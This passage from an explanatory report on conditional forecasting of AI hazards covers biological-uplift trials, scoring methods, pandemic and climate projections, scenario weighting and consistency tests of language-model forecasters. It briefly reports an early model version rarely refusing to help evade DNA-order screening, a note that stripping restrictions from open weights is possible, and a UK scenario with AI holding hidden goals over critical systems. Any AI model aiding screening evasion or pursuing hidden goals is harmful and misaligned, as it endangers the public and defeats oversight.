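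This is consistent with the trial, because Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models the novices used, and a developer can reasonably apply safeguards before it has proof that a model helps. But so far only the condition about an announcement has been met, and no trial has found that novices succeed more often with a model's help.

The newer decisions also show how much judgement an announcement can involve. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But feasibility scores remained low, with no team's report above 3 out of 10, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains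 that nobody knows what result would have changed it.

A condition's definition can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2). A forecaster who conditions on a model reaching CB-2 therefore has to specify which version they mean.

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump in biological ability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). A trial of novices can't measure that ability, because a person does the work in such a trial.

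Trials of novices also leave out trained people who misuse AI. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Such users already have many of the skills the novices lacked, so they might benefit more from a model that is good at troubleshooting.

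### Whether the safeguard condition holds

The forecast of 0.4% assumed that both kinds of safeguard were in place, and so far that is only partly true. Anthropic restricts the general public's use of Claude Fable 5.2 for biology and gives vetted organisations access to the less restricted Mythos version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its full safeguards, refused every request for help evading the screening of DNA orders. An early version without the outer layer of filters had rarely refused, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it.

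The strength of such safeguards changes over time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work, such as virology, that could also help an attacker. If a question were only about whether safeguards exist, its answer would be the same before and after that change.

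The experts also assumed that the weights of frontier models would stay private. Developers still publish the weights of powerful models, and anyone who has the weights can remove a model's restrictions. If AI did enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' forecasts would therefore imply a risk between 0.4% and 1.25%, depending on how well the remaining safeguards protect against it.

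## How can a conditional forecast be scored?

People usually score a probability by comparing it with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. This works for a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, as the condition about the virology test did, but many conditions never come true.

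### Conditions that never hold

If a question asks what will happen under a compute cap and no government imposes one, the question is void and even an absurd forecast goes unpenalized. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish two ways for a conditional forecast to be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right for every condition that could still occur once the forecast is public, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that could not, though ordinary scores can't test counterfactual correctness.

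They give the example of an epidemic in which a wave of infections is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials act on the forecast. As with the self-defeating warnings described earlier, only a conditional forecast can be right, in this case 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Officials then impose distancing, no wave comes, and the forecaster gets a perfect score. But a forecast of 60% and 0% would have led to the same decision and the same score, and nobody would have found out that the 60% was wrong.

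The forecasts that do get a score may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a serious AI incident in each of 100 countries if that country adopts a licensing law. Suppose also that AI has already caused visible trouble in 20 of the countries, and that those 20 are much more likely to adopt the law.

| | Visible trouble | No visible trouble | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
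| Countries | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Countries that adopt the law | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| True chance of an incident with the law | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |

Only 14 of the 100 forecasts get a score, because only 14 countries adopted the law. The expected rate of incidents in those countries is about 15%, so a forecast of 20% looks reasonable, but the rate would have been 5.6% if every country had adopted the law. A government with no visible trouble that relied on this track record would overestimate its risk tenfold. With only 14 countries, there is also a 10% chance of seeing no incidents.

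Another problem is that forecasts about AI often share one condition. Someone who answers 50 questions conditional on a worldwide slowdown in compute will get either 50 scores or none. Even 50 scores would be much weaker evidence than 50 separate tests, because they would all come from a single slowdown.

### Conditions that half hold

The world often comes close to a scenario without matching it. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, imagine an airline that projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% increase in travel. Travel then rises by 3%. If the airline's earnings differ from both projections, it can't tell whether the error came from its model or from scenarios that didn't match the actual increase.

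Howerton and Lessler call the two sources of error scenario deviation and model miscalibration, which correspond to input error and model error. Let P(x) be the projection for input x, O(x) the outcome that would really follow from x, and x* the input that occurred. Then

P(x) − O(x*) = [P(x) − O(x)] + [O(x) − O(x*)].

The left side is the apparent error, which anyone can observe. The first bracket is the model error and the second is the input error. Nobody can observe O(x) unless x happened, so separating these two errors requires extra assumptions.

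The apparent error can be misleading, as the earlier formula for the wait until a threshold, T = D / (c · g), shows. Suppose the forecaster uses D = 6 and c = 1.5 and publishes two scenarios, one in which compute doubles twice a year and one in which it doubles once a year. In fact compute doubles 1.25 times a year and the true value of c is 2, so the threshold arrives after 2.4 years.

| Doublings of compute per year | Forecast wait | Apparent error | Model error | Input error |
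|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fast scenario) | 2.0 years | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| 1 (slow scenario) | 4.0 years | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 1.25 (rerun with the actual input) | 3.2 years | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

The fast scenario looks accurate only because the model was too slow and the assumption about compute was too fast, so the two errors offset each other. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the absolute sizes of the two errors instead. By that measure, the fast scenario was off by 1.4 years and the slow one by 1.6, so they were about equally inaccurate.

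They argue that planners should care most about the model error in the scenarios they were given, because planners based their decisions on those projections. Rerunning the model with the actual input gives the model error for that input only. In the table, that error is 0.8 years, compared with 0.5 in the fast scenario and 1.0 in the slow one. Two models can have the same error at the actual input and very different errors at other inputs.

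### Three ways to estimate the model error

Howerton and Lessler compare three methods.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Score the nearest scenario | Compare the outcome only with scenarios that turned out close to reality | The remaining gap between scenario and reality doesn't matter |
| Infer the errors | Rerun each model with the actual inputs in many places, see how its error varies with the input, and estimate the error at the inputs it originally assumed | The reruns are honest, and the inputs varied between places for reasons unrelated to the models' errors |
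| Estimate the missing outcomes | Fit a curve to actual inputs and outcomes in many places, and use it to estimate what would have happened in each scenario | The curve has the right shape and allows for other important differences between places |

The researchers tested the methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places. Because they had written the simulation, they could calculate what would have happened at any level of vaccination. Several imperfect models projected the size of each epidemic at 30% and 50% vaccination. The actual vaccination level was between these two and differed from place to place.

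Scoring the nearest scenario gave biased estimates of the model error in both scenarios. Sometimes a wrong vaccination assumption offset the model error and made a bad projection look good, and sometimes it made a nearly perfect projection look bad. The other two methods came much closer to the true average error. Inferring the errors reproduced their full distribution in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10 of 20.

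The fitted curve overestimated epidemics at low vaccination where the disease spread fastest. Real epidemics level off as people become immune, and the epidemic models captured this better than the curve. But the mistake shifted every model's estimated error by the same amount, so it did not distort the differences between models. Howerton and Lessler usually prefer to estimate the missing outcomes because researchers can use established methods of causal inference, but they recommend using both approaches where possible.

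The test was easy because the imperfect models had nearly the right structure, the researchers knew every input and outcome exactly, and each projection was a single number instead of a range. A method that fails in these conditions will probably fail on real data, but one that succeeds could still fail there.

### Pandemic projections

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tried the nearest-scenario method on real projections. The Hub asked teams of modellers to project cases, hospitalisations and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. Each round usually had four scenarios, which combined high or low values of two uncertain inputs, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant. The Hub published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, and the teams made nearly 1.8 million projections.

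In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first compared the scenarios with what happened. They could check 19 of the 28 ranges of assumptions, and 14 of those contained the true value for most of the period. But the scenarios stayed close to reality for only 22 weeks on average before an unanticipated variant took over, which happened in 7 of the 14 rounds. In another case, the Omicron variant arrived before the Hub could publish its projections.

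To isolate the model error, the researchers dropped the weeks after an unexpected variant took over and kept only the scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the material. They then scored the Hub's combined projection, which pools the teams' forecasts.

Projections were usually more accurate while their assumptions held. Leaving out the weeks after an unexpected variant appeared improved the average score, or left it unchanged, in 64 of 84 comparisons. Some of that improvement may have come from dropping the weeks furthest in the future, which are harder to predict. When only the weeks before an unexpected variant were scored, the scenario with assumptions closest to what happened scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, other projections scored better despite having less accurate assumptions.

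Considerable model error remained even when the assumptions were close to the truth. The combined projection's 95% ranges contained the actual number of hospitalisations 80% of the time, compared with 42% for a typical single team. Hospitals most need a warning when cases, hospitalisations or deaths are rising, but the combined projection showed an increase in only 24% of those periods.

The projections did worst during the Delta wave, although the scenarios covered the right range for how easily that variant spread. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. A scenario can therefore get its stated inputs right and still fail because of something it left out. The Omicron projections were much better, partly because early data from South Africa helped the Hub choose its scenarios. For cases and hospitalisations, they beat other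 modellers' forecasts made only four weeks ahead.

Choosing the nearest scenario afterwards also favours the forecaster, who gets several attempts. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that rerunning the models with the observed inputs might be a better test. They didn't test whether the teams correctly estimated the difference between two scenarios, such as one with childhood vaccination and one without. A government deciding whether to vaccinate children needs that difference more than it needs either projection.

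### Climate projections

Climate scientists have had decades to compare projections with outcomes. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. Each projection assumed a path for radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. For 8 of the 17, the assumed path was well outside estimates of the actual forcing.

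The researchers did not rerun the old models. They instead compared how much warming each projection, and the real world, showed per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF,

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing caused by doubling carbon dioxide. Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming over time. After the correction for forcing, 14 of the 17 matched.

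Three warming scenarios published by James Hansen and colleagues in 1988 show how the correction works. Scenario B, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics still cite it as a failure. But it assumed forcing that rose 27% faster than actual forcing did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Much of the error therefore came from the inputs, mainly overestimates of methane and the industrial gases called halocarbons.

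The correction also showed that some projections had been right by luck. Five projections matched only after it, while one from 1970 stopped matching. Several early models left out the ocean's slow absorption of heat, so they projected too much warming for a given amount of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two mistakes partly cancelled. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the 1970 projection's score fell from 0.91 to 0.41. The average for all 17 projections stayed at 0.69.

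A match is also easier after the correction, because uncertainty about the actual forcing widens the range of acceptable answers. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that it isn't obvious how to correct for forcing when its true value is uncertain. Most of that uncertainty comes from aerosols, small particles that mainly cool the planet.

### Worlds that can run twice

If a forecast is about a simulation, researchers can get the missing outcome by saving the simulation's state, changing one thing and running it again. According to *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), earlier evaluations of counterfactual forecasts relied on such artificial data or on conditions that really occurred. The paper proposes checking whether a forecast is consistent with past data and with the stated condition. This check requires no known outcome, but a forecast can pass it and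 still be wrong.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FOCUS on this idea. Hundreds of people predicted how complex simulations would have turned out if something had been different. IARPA reports that the programme helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures.

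*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a poster from one contractor's team, describes a study in which teams of three analysed simulated games for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. Combining each person's earlier and final forecasts reduced the team's error by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the actual outcomes increased the error by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, and the poster doesn't report how accurate the teams were overall. Still, the second result is a reason not to assume that people with good records on ordinary questions will also be best at counterfactual ones.

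In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested AI models in a similar way, using the strategy game Freeciv. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen later. The researchers then copy the saved game, switch one civilisation to a republic or give it 500 gold, and play the changed version forward. Each of nine AI models made better forecasts of the changed game when it was told about the change, though the average gains were only 0.013 to 0.062.

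A tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one. Its score worsened to 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was reacting to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It may have overreacted, or the changed game may have been harder to predict. The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

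A simulation can also run many times from the same starting point. Researchers could then compare a forecast of 30% with how often the event happens, rather than with a single outcome. No such test exists for forecasts of AI progress, because the simulation would depend on assumptions about how compute affects capability, and the test is supposed to check those assumptions.

### What carries over to AI

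Forecasters can already correct an AI forecast for its inputs. For example, they have rerun Davidson's 2023 model with newer figures for compute and algorithms. This rerun is less informative than the climate review for several reasons.

Physics gives climate scientists independent reasons to expect that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and to treat warming as roughly proportional to gradual changes in forcing. The link between compute and capability is a trend only a few years old, and it seems to have changed in 2026, when time horizons grew about twice as fast as before. A model that gives accurate results when rerun with the inputs of 2019 to 2025 may therefore still be wrong about 2030.

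Actual inputs are also hard to establish. Developers publish little about how they use compute, and algorithmic efficiency is even harder to establish because researchers often estimate it from the capabilities of new AI systems. If a forecaster uses that estimate as an actual input, the forecasting model will tend to reproduce the observed capabilities even if its account of progress is wrong. A fair rerun needs a measure of efficiency that isn't derived from the capabilities being forecast.

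The two better methods in Howerton and Lessler's simulation need many places with different inputs. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for intelligence analysts, who can't observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war. A researcher could treat AI developers as the places, since some have far more compute than others. But only a few are at the frontier, and they copy one another's methods. Those with the most compute usually have more staff and data too, so a curve fitted across developers would mix up the effects of all three.

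A rerun also tests a model only near the inputs that occurred. If compute keeps growing quickly, a successful rerun will provide little evidence about a tenfold cut. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* notes that the assumptions behind counterfactual answers are most fragile under extreme conditions. This problem affected the climate review's score for Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing stopped growing after 2000. The score fell from 0.66 to 0.28 after the correction, partly because the method assumes that forcing changes gradually.

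The pandemic projections show that a scenario may stay valid for only a limited time. Reasoning models changed AI forecasting much as a new variant changed epidemic forecasting, by adding an input that older scenarios hadn't included. An AI forecaster can prepare by stating in advance which developments would make a scenario invalid, then scoring the months before and after such a development separately.

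### What to record now

Howerton and Lessler recommend that forecasters plan the evaluation when they design the scenarios. Otherwise they can choose the most flattering method later. For a forecast of an AI hazard threshold, the record should contain at least the following:

- The path of each input, with numbers for every year, such as "the largest developer's R&D compute grows 3.3-fold a year from 2027 to 2029". The record should also give the assumed path of inputs that are the same in every scenario, and name the source that will supply the actual figures.
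- The model itself, including its code, parameter values and exact version. Forecasters often improve their models, and a rerun of the improved version would test a forecast that nobody made at the time.
- The definition of the outcome, including the version of the threshold and the set of test tasks. Both may change before the forecast resolves.
- The rules for scoring, including how close the actual input must be to the assumed one and what would make the scenario invalid.

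Inputs should be measurable on a continuous scale where possible. "Compute doubles every year" is easier to score than "compute is scarce", because a researcher can calculate how far actual growth was from doubling. If a scenario combines several inputs, such as slow compute growth and a new law, the forecaster should also record a separate forecast for each one. Otherwise nobody can score the forecast if only the law passes.

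People who forecast by judgement have no code to rerun, and once they know the outcome they can't reliably say what they would have predicted. They can instead answer in advance for several values of the input. Suppose a forecaster expects a wait of 4 years if compute doubles once a year, 2.7 years if it doubles 1.5 times a year and 2 years if it doubles twice a year. If compute then doubles 1.25 times a year, anyone can take the midpoint of the first two answers, about 3.3 years, as the forecast and score it against what happened.

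## How do planners combine conditional forecasts into one judgement?

A planner with several conditional forecasts of the same event can multiply each one by the probability of its condition and add up the results. This is the law of total probability, which the earlier biological example applied to a single yes-or-no condition. For an event B and scenarios s₁ to sₙ,

P(B) = P(s₁) · P(B | s₁) + … + P(sₙ) · P(B | sₙ).

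The probabilities of the scenarios are the weights, and they must add up to 100%.

### A worked case

Suppose a planner wants the chance that some model will cross a threshold by the end of 2028. The numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of crossing | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing at its recent rate, with no cap | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Compute growth slows, with no cap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
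| Governments cap compute | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.555 |

A second planner accepts all three conditional forecasts but thinks a slowdown is more likely, and gives the scenarios weights of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, for a total of about 0.48. The two planners' answers differ by seven percentage points, even though they agree about how compute affects the danger. Each row of the table avoids input error by fixing the inputs, but weighting the rows reintroduces that error.

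A wrong weight changes the total more when the forecasts in the rows are further apart. Moving 10 points of weight from continued growth to a slowdown lowers the total by 3 points, while moving them to the cap lowers it by 5.5. Wrong weights would matter much less in the economists' survey, where growth forecasts were similar in every scenario. The total stays between 15% and 70% whatever the weights, so the table is informative even for someone who distrusts all of them.

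The conditional forecasts can be wrong too. A 10-point error in the first row, the forecast for continued growth, changes the total by 6 points, but the same error in the last row changes it by only 1. A planner with little time should therefore check the first row first.

### Choosing the scenarios

The formula works only if exactly one scenario can come true. "Compute growth slows" and "governments cap compute" would overlap because a cap could cause the slowdown, so a planner who weighted them separately would count some futures twice. The words "with no cap" in the table prevent this overlap. The planner can first estimate the chance of a cap, then divide the remaining probability between growth and a slowdown.

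The scenarios also have to cover every possibility, which usually requires a row for "none of these". Suppose the three scenarios have a combined probability of 90%. The total chance of a crossing is then 0.9 × 0.555 plus 0.1 times the chance of a crossing in an unforeseen future, which gives between 50% and 60%. A planner who leaves out the extra row assumes that unforeseen futures are, on average, as dangerous as the foreseen ones. That would be wrong if, for example, someone found a training method that needed far less compute.

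A planner should combine forecasts only if they predict the same event, and should check each one for unstated conditions. If a model of compute growth assumes that no new law will pass, the planner should put its forecast in a row for growth without a new law, not one for growth in general.

A policy's row should contain the plain conditional forecast, which includes whatever planners would learn about the danger from the policy's adoption. In the earlier example of a pause, these forecasts combine to the correct overall risk of 11.7%. Combining the risks under an imposed policy instead would give 13.4%, but those risks are the right ones for deciding whether to pause.

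### Combining dates

The planner should average the probabilities for each date across scenarios, rather than the median dates that forecasters often give for each scenario. The table extends the worked case.

| By the end of | Continued growth | Slowdown | Cap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 38% |
| 2028 | 70% | 40% | 15% | 56% |
| 2030 | 85% | 60% | 30% | 72% |
| 2035 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 86% |

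The median date is the end of 2027 with continued growth, about the end of 2029 with a slowdown and the end of 2035 with a cap. The weighted average of these dates is around May 2029, but the combined probability passes 50% about eight months earlier, around September 2028.

The average of the medians can also change when the near-term danger hardly does. If the forecaster delayed the median under a cap to 2060 but left the probabilities up to 2030 alone, the average would move to late 2031, while the combined probabilities up to 2030 would stay the same. A scenario that never reaches a 50% chance also has no median to average.

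### Linked inputs

Policy, investment and compute affect one another, so a planner can't estimate the chance of each separately and multiply the results. Suppose an investment slump has a 30% chance and a cap on compute has a 20% chance, and either one is nearly enough to keep AI systems from becoming dangerous by 2028. The chance that at least one happens is 44% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 30% to 50% depending on how likely they are to occur together.

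| What happens | Probability if unrelated | Probability if linked | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 65% | 70% |
| Slump only | 24% | 15% | 20% |
| Cap only | 14% | 5% | 20% |
| Both | 6% | 15% | 15% |

The combined chance of a crossing is 48% if the slump and the cap are unrelated and 52% if they are linked. The link raises the risk because the two obstacles occur together more often, which leaves more futures with neither. When they do occur together, the second obstacle lowers the chance only a little further. The link would matter less if each obstacle lowered the chance by the same amount whether or not the other was present.

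A simulation can account for links between investment, compute and policy by drawing the inputs in sequence. In each run, the forecaster first draws whether investment slumps, then a rate of compute growth consistent with that result, then whether a government imposes a cap given both. If a cap would discourage investors, the simulation has to repeat these steps for each year. Drawing each input from its own separate range would produce many runs in which investment slumps but compute still grows rapidly.

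### Do forecasters' answers add up?

People often give probabilities that don't fit together, as some did in both the tree study and the economists' survey.

An expert's conditional forecasts can contradict their direct forecast, and the contradiction can be useful. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of an expert who first puts the chance of an event at 10%. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the first event would be if the related event did or didn't happen. Combining those estimates gives 13%. (For instance, the related event might have a 30% chance of happening, and the first event a 25% chance if it does and an 8% chance if it doesn't.) The difference suggests that the related event matters and that the expert had not fully allowed for it. But the example is only an illustration, and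 it doesn't show that 13% is more accurate than 10%.

AI models can answer hundreds of conditional questions cheaply, so planners may increasingly ask them instead of human forecasters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested several models on ten kinds of logically related questions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One test checked whether forecasts obeyed the law of total probability for a yes-or-no condition. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed it on 45% to 47% of question sets. A contradiction counted as a failure only if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

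The best models have since become much more consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as a log of inspections of a faulty machine. In separate conversations, each model estimated the chance of an outcome, the chance of each possible hidden cause and the chance of the outcome given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate of the outcome differed from the one calculated from the other estimates by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

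The models did almost perfectly on artificial problems that gave every probability, because these required only calculation. They did worse when the records used words such as "usually" and the outcome required several linked claims to be true. On those problems, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was large enough to turn a 50% forecast into 69%. Planners who work from experts' written reports face problems more like the harder ones.

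In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct answer and the answer combined from the question's parts went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A planner can therefore treat a large gap as a warning before the outcome is known, but can't tell from it which answer to trust. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while Claude Haiku 5.5's and DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers had smaller errors on average.

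How the planner asks the questions matters as well. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future share returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against their answers. (A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities contradict each other.) The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models. They studied one model, GPT-OSS-120B, in more detail:

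- Its answers became less consistent when the questions linked two shares or two days, much as scenario questions link compute to a later crossing.
- Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, also made them less consistent.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model nearly always repeated itself.
- Asking all 14 questions about one share in a single request removed almost all the contradictions.

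A planner may do better to ask a model for the weights and conditional forecasts separately, check the answers for inconsistencies, and then ask the model to reconsider them together. If the model is given all the questions at once, it can adjust its numbers to fit each other, and the planner loses the warning that inconsistencies provide.

Consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the law of total probability, but the forecasts are useless. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

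Resolving contradictions by looking at the reasoning behind them seems to work better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1. They generated related questions for each original question, including sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The system's probabilities for each set should have added up to 100%, but its squared errors suggest that the totals were typically off by about 47 percentage points. A planner who asks an AI system for the weight of each scenario separately could have the same problem.

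Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers removed all the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. The trained model's gain fell to 2.7% when it was not given the reasoning. A planner whose weights add up to 130% should therefore find out why before scaling them down. But the study did not test conditional forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence about combining scenarios.

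### The dispute over scenario probabilities

Some planners refuse to weight scenarios by likelihood. Climate scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether to do so. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Their creators held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

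The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios.

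*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) gives the arguments for and against using probabilities. Supporters say that good decisions under uncertainty depend on probabilities, and that if experts don't supply them, decision-makers will make up their own for political reasons.

Lempert and colleagues accept that probabilities work well for well-defined problems, but question their use for emissions. Future emissions depend on interacting social and economic changes, and the past may be a poor guide to them. They also argue that officials tend to believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their existing priorities, and that people treat a published probability as a fact about the world even when it summarises little more than opinion.

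One approach starts with the available policies. Analysts test each policy in many simulated futures, look for the ones in which it fails, and ask how likely those failures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. They consider probabilities only at the end, and only for the few uncertainties that could change the decision.

The same method works on the AI example. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of a crossing by 2028 is above 40%. Let *w* be the weight on continued compute growth, and divide the rest between a slowdown and a cap in a ratio of three to one, as both planners did. The total is then

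0.34 + 0.36*w*,

which is above 40% whenever *w* is more than about 0.17. The planners gave *w* values of 0.6 and 0.4, so both should buy the safeguard and have no need to settle their disagreement. If the safeguard were worth buying only above 50%, the deciding value of *w* would be about 0.45, and they would have to settle it.

The dispute resurfaced in 2020 over RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected that people were treating this worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy, and recommended assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

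Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that the IPCC should point out that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios. But they thought a single set of best estimates would give officials a false sense of certainty and lead to expensive corrections if conditions changed unexpectedly. Coastal defences, for example, take a long time to build and may last more than 50 years, while sea-level rise is very uncertain after 2050. They recommended plans that include early actions that keep later options open, and agreed warning signs that officials can use to decide when to change the plan.

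If a report gives no weights for its scenarios, readers may supply their own, as the misuse of the climate scenario RCP8.5 shows. But a single combined figure such as 55.5% doesn't show how much it depends on the weights. A planner can avoid both problems by publishing the table of conditional forecasts, a range of weights and the weight at which the decision would change.

Many AI scenarios end in 2030, so forecasters can check the weights they assigned within a year or two, an advantage climate planners lack. Probabilities are harder to justify for the policy rows, because governments have not yet decided whether to cap compute, and the forecast itself may influence their decision.

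### Government scenarios to 2030

The main government scenarios for AI don't include probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published for British officials in June 2026, describes five scenarios and treats their likelihood as outside its scope.

| Scenario | AI ability by 2030 | Misuse and control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences mostly keep pace with attackers |
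| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Shared international standards prevent most severe misuse |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Systems are generally safe, but many people lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems |

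A planner can't simply put weights on these five scenarios and apply the law of total probability. The Government Office for Science says they are not mutually exclusive and expects the real future to include elements of each. They also don't cover every possibility, because even the lowest capability score assumes that AI in 2030 will be substantially better than in 2026, which leaves out a plateau.

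Equal weights are also a poor guess because of how the office chose its original scenarios. In 2023 it identified five major uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, which need not be the most likely. The 2026 version uses the same general method with six uncertainties.

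Compute becomes scarce after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and AI systems are equally capable in the two scenarios, but misuse is much worse in Open Frontier because more people can obtain powerful models. A planner concerned about attacks would therefore need separate rows for how widely models are available, even if they knew how fast compute would grow.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler set of four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. A scenario that can't be ruled out may still have anything from a small to a large chance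 of happening, so planners can't use this conclusion to weight the scenarios.

These four scenarios come closer to covering every possibility without overlapping, but like those in the economists' survey, they assume much of what a hazard forecast should predict. The OECD reports that they contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of the risks of advanced AI (on the same page as *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*).

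British officials have mainly used scenarios to test plans. According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government used the 2023 scenarios to see how policies would hold up in different futures, and there is still regular demand for them. The office now encourages each department to write a more detailed version for its own area, and offers to help. It doesn't report whether any decisions turned out better as a result.

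Officials may also want forecasts designed around the decisions they have to make. At a June conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from the questions policymakers care about. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, wanted predictions to inform officials until a decision is due, and a person to take responsibility for the choice.

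### When to keep the scenarios separate

If a planner will know the input before having to decide, combining the forecasts throws away useful information. Suppose an agency will decide in late 2027 whether to pay for a safeguard that is worth its cost above a 50% risk. By then, compute and spending data should show fairly well which scenario is coming true. The agency can keep a table like this one:

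| If the data show | Chance of crossing by the end of 2028 | Then |
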